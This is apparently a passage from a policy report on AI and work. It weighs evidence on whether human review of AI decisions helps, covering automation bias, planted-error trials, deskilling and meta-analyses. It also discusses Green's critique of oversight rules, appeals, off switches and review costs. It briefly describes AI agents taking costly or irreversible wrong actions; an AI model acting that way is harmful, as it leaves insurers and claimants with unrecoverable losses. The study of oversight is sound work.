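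The contract preference is meant to discourage companies from moving jobs abroad, not from automating them. A company that replaced 1,000 American call-center workers with a chatbot run from Texas would not have relocated its call center. The right to reach a person would protect some jobs because companies would need staff to take the transferred calls, but the number of jobs would depend on how many callers asked for a person.

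A purchasing preference could instead reward suppliers for keeping human staff to answer calls. Suppose an agency treats bids that rely mainly on AI as if they were 10% more expensive. One company bids $6 million to answer calls with human staff, and another bids $5.6 million to answer most of them with a chatbot. The agency counts the second bid as $6.16 million and chooses the human staff, paying $400,000 more. If the chatbot company had bid $3 million, the agency would have counted the bid as $3.3 million and chosen the chatbot.

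Like the automation tax in Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model, the preference stops only automation that saves little. It also shares the tax's practical weakness, because the agency has to decide how much AI makes a bid "mainly AI", and a bidder could hire a few people to fall just below the threshold. But an agency can check this more easily than a tax office can, because it has a contract with the supplier, can require monthly staffing records and can withhold payment if the promised people are not answering the phones.

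## Experiments on whether human oversight works

Rules that require human oversight assume that a person who checks an AI system's decisions will improve them. Experiments only partly support this. People usually do better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI system together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. Reviewers often accept wrong advice, and once a system is more accurate than they are, their corrections can introduce more errors than they fix. The better reasons for keeping a person in charge are that someone can take responsibility for a decision, hear an appeal or switch the system off.

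### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked. For each mammogram, they saw a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

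| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. The experiment did not use a real AI product, so it measures how radiologists respond to advice presented as coming from AI. A real product might make fewer mistakes.

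*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

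Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. The effect of reading a wrong answer was probably larger, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

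### Choosing which advice to follow

Reviewers also reject a lot of advice, but not necessarily because they are catching mistakes. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. They followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not the system was biased.

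If 20 of a system's 100 recommendations are unfair and a reviewer rejects 45% without regard to fairness, the reviewer rejects 9 unfair recommendations and 36 fair ones. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's in-house policy research group, concluded that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

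People can also add their own bias by relying on advice selectively. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave participants pretrial case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions. That can happen if people give a high score more weight for some defendants than for others.

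### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who rarely does the work unaided may lose the ability to spot errors, or never acquire it. The best-known experiment on this was done with students. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 during math practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that nobody could use AI for. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

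Those students were still learning, whereas an experienced claims handler already has skills that could fade, so the result applies more to future reviewers than to current ones. It matters for future reviewers because firms have been hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. If an insurer's new handlers only approve a model's answers, the insurer may have nobody able to check those answers once its experienced handlers retire.

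### People and AI, separately and together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known meta-analysis on this question, combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them with AI that predicts or classifies rather than generates text. It measured results in standard deviations, which put scores from different tests on a common scale. People with AI scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of the person and the AI working separately.

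*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that human-AI combinations scored 0.46 above the better of the two where people were stronger, and 0.54 below it where the AI was stronger. According to MIT Sloan, the losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Most oversight involves decisions, such as whether to pay a claim, so the gains on creative tasks are of little use to a benefits agency.

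In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched the literature and extracted results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, so a typical person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

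The loss shrinks to 0.20 but remains when eight unusual experiments are excluded. The estimate also rests on a small share of the studies, and individual experiments differ widely. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Because they included only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models in the data are probably well behind those now on sale. Newer models would widen the AI's lead in many tasks, and in the earlier analysis, combinations of humans and AI lost most when the AI was stronger.

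The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because people and machines made different errors that canceled out. Pooling differs from ordinary oversight, where a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first is likely to repeat its errors.

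### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). It decides what to ask about the patient, orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive. It scored 83% on a benchmark of complex cases (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026).

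| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians were generalists working alone, and many of the journal's cases would normally go to specialists. The study did not measure what happened to real patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study. The experiment also did not test physicians as reviewers of the system's answers. But the gap between the system and the physicians is so wide that a second opinion from a generalist is no longer obviously valuable.

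Whether a review improves accuracy depends on how many mistakes the reviewer corrects and how many right answers the reviewer spoils. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and d the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review helps only if

(1 − a) × c > a × d

At 83% accuracy, c must be almost five times as large as d. The table shows what happens to 1,000 cases if the reviewer corrects 40% of mistakes and wrongly changes 10% of right answers.

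| Right answers from the AI alone | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 50 | 650 |
| 800 | 80 | 80 | 800 |
| 950 | 20 | 95 | 875 |
| 990 | 4 | 99 | 895 |

A reviewer who improves a mediocre AI system can make an excellent one worse. A reviewer who learns that a system is almost always right will probably intervene less, and will then miss more of the remaining mistakes. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) found a related "dominance trap" in seven clinical datasets, where gains from combining people and AI were hard to achieve when the AI performed very well.

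Physicians can fail to benefit from good advice as well as be misled by bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

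This weakens the case for having a person who is less accurate than the machine approve each decision. There is still a case for giving people the jobs that the machine cannot do from its inputs, such as noticing that a file belongs to another patient or finding out which treatment a patient would accept.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the checking the policies require. Second, the promise of a human check makes it acceptable for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

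When oversight fails, the human reviewer takes the blame. A benefits office might buy an inaccurate model and give each caseworker 30 seconds to approve a decision, or 960 decisions in an eight-hour day. When a wrongful denial comes to light, a caseworker's name is on it, though the agency's leaders chose both the model and the workload. Green told the *Financial Times* that his example of a tight schedule is common: "they have many cases to review" (Hindi 2025, in *Green*).

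Green would shift the burden to the agency, which would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that its planned form of oversight works in tests. The public would review that evidence before the agency could adopt the system. Most of the purchasing rules in force require a trained person with authority, but not proof that this person catches mistakes.

### What accuracy scores leave out

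Accuracy is only one reason to have a person in charge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for real human control. The system has to respond to its users' reasons, and its behavior has to be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. A person who meets the second condition can explain a decision and be disciplined for it, which a claimant can't expect of a model, however accurate.

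The reply does not justify review by a caseworker with 30 seconds per decision, who understands little and has little influence. It is a better argument for appeals. If 3% of the people affected by 100,000 decisions a year appeal and each appeal takes an hour, the agency needs 3,000 hours of careful work, compared with 10,000 hours to spend six minutes on every decision. People who appeal can also bring facts that were never in the file. But some people who receive a wrong decision will not know it is wrong or will lack the time to fight it, so an agency that relies on appeals would also have to check a random sample of decisions itself.

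The power to stop a system matters more when AI acts instead of advising. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can take wrong actions that are costly or irreversible. Developers can't list every possible failure in advance, so people have to supervise agents while they run. An insurer that discovers after a month that an agent has paid the wrong accounts may never recover the money. Companies still seem to limit how far agents go on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

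Green is therefore right about routine approval of every decision, at least for systems that outperform their reviewers. His objection is much weaker against appeals, sample checks and an off switch, which do not require a person to judge each case better than the system does.

### Designs that helped reviewers

Dividing the work between people and AI is among the more promising designs. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two alone. For example, a claims model could estimate the damage from photographs while the handler interviews the customer, instead of both judging the whole claim. Gains over people working alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these patterns come from comparing different experiments, so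 other differences between the experiments could explain them.

Making people decide before they see the AI's answer can also help, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. It keeps the AI's answer from becoming the reviewer's starting point. The pooled diagnoses support this, since people made different kinds of errors from the machines and did not pick up the machines' errors. When the reviewer's answer differs from the AI's, the agency can send the case to a second person.

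Authority and time are weaker protections than the rules imply. The radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan could reject any suggestion, and the doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, yet many of them accepted wrong advice. Reviewers need authority to correct errors, but these trials did not vary authority or time, so they can't show how much extra time would help someone who now has 30 seconds.

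Evidence on training is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they receive training in AI or when the AI is part of a collaborative workflow. But the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed planted errors. Training may help people use good advice without teaching them to spot mistakes.

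These results may not carry over to real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Participants know that they are being watched and that the session will end in an hour or so. A reviewer in the third year of approving claims would probably be less alert.

### What review costs

The table gives the yearly cost of several ways an insurer could check a claims model. It assumes the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and that each handler works 1,800 hours and costs $53,825, including $3,825 in employer payroll tax, or $29.90 an hour. Two rows use 519 seconds, the time physicians in Goh and colleagues' study took per case with AI, as a reasonable guess for how long a careful look at a difficult file takes.

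| Review | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers | Cost | Payroll tax included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim, 30 seconds | 833 | 0.5 | $24,900 | $1,800 |
| Every claim, 6 minutes | 10,000 | 5.6 | $299,000 | $21,300 |
| Every claim, 519 seconds | 14,417 | 8.0 | $431,100 | $30,600 |
| The most doubtful 30% of claims, 519 seconds | 4,325 | 2.4 | $129,300 | $9,200 |
| Handler decides every claim first, 54 minutes | 90,000 | 50 | $2,691,300 | $191,300 |

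Handlers' judgment is most independent when they decide every claim before seeing the model's answer. This saves no labor, so it also protects all 50 handlers' jobs, but few insurers would choose it for routine claims. A sensible compromise is for handlers to decide a random 5% of claims unaided, which takes 4,500 hours and costs about $135,000. This keeps their skills in use and lets the insurer measure how often the model is wrong.

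Reviewing only doubtful cases costs even less, but it works only if the system can identify which of its answers are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by 0.3 points. Reaching a reliability target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other. At 519 seconds per case, that difference would cost the insurer about $41,000 a year, which a buyer who compared only the systems' accuracy would miss.

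As AI becomes more accurate, human review costs more per corrected mistake. If a model is right on 95% of 100,000 claims and reviewers with six minutes per claim correct 40% of its mistakes, they correct 2,000 mistakes at about $150 each. If the model is right on 99% of the claims, they correct 400 at about $750 each, before counting any correct answers they change to wrong ones. That could be worthwhile for a serious mistake, such as a wrongly denied disability benefit, but not for a $60 overpayment.

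Careful oversight consists almost entirely of people's time, so taxes on labor make it more expensive. When the choice between human reviewers and a second AI model that checks the first is close, the payroll tax could tip it toward the AI model.

However, payroll tax is a minor reason for cutting review time. Cutting it from six minutes to 30 seconds per claim saves the insurer about $274,000, of which only about $19,500 is payroll tax. A payroll tax cut would make real oversight slightly cheaper, but an insurer would still save a great deal by rushing its reviewers unless a rule or contract set a minimum standard for their work.
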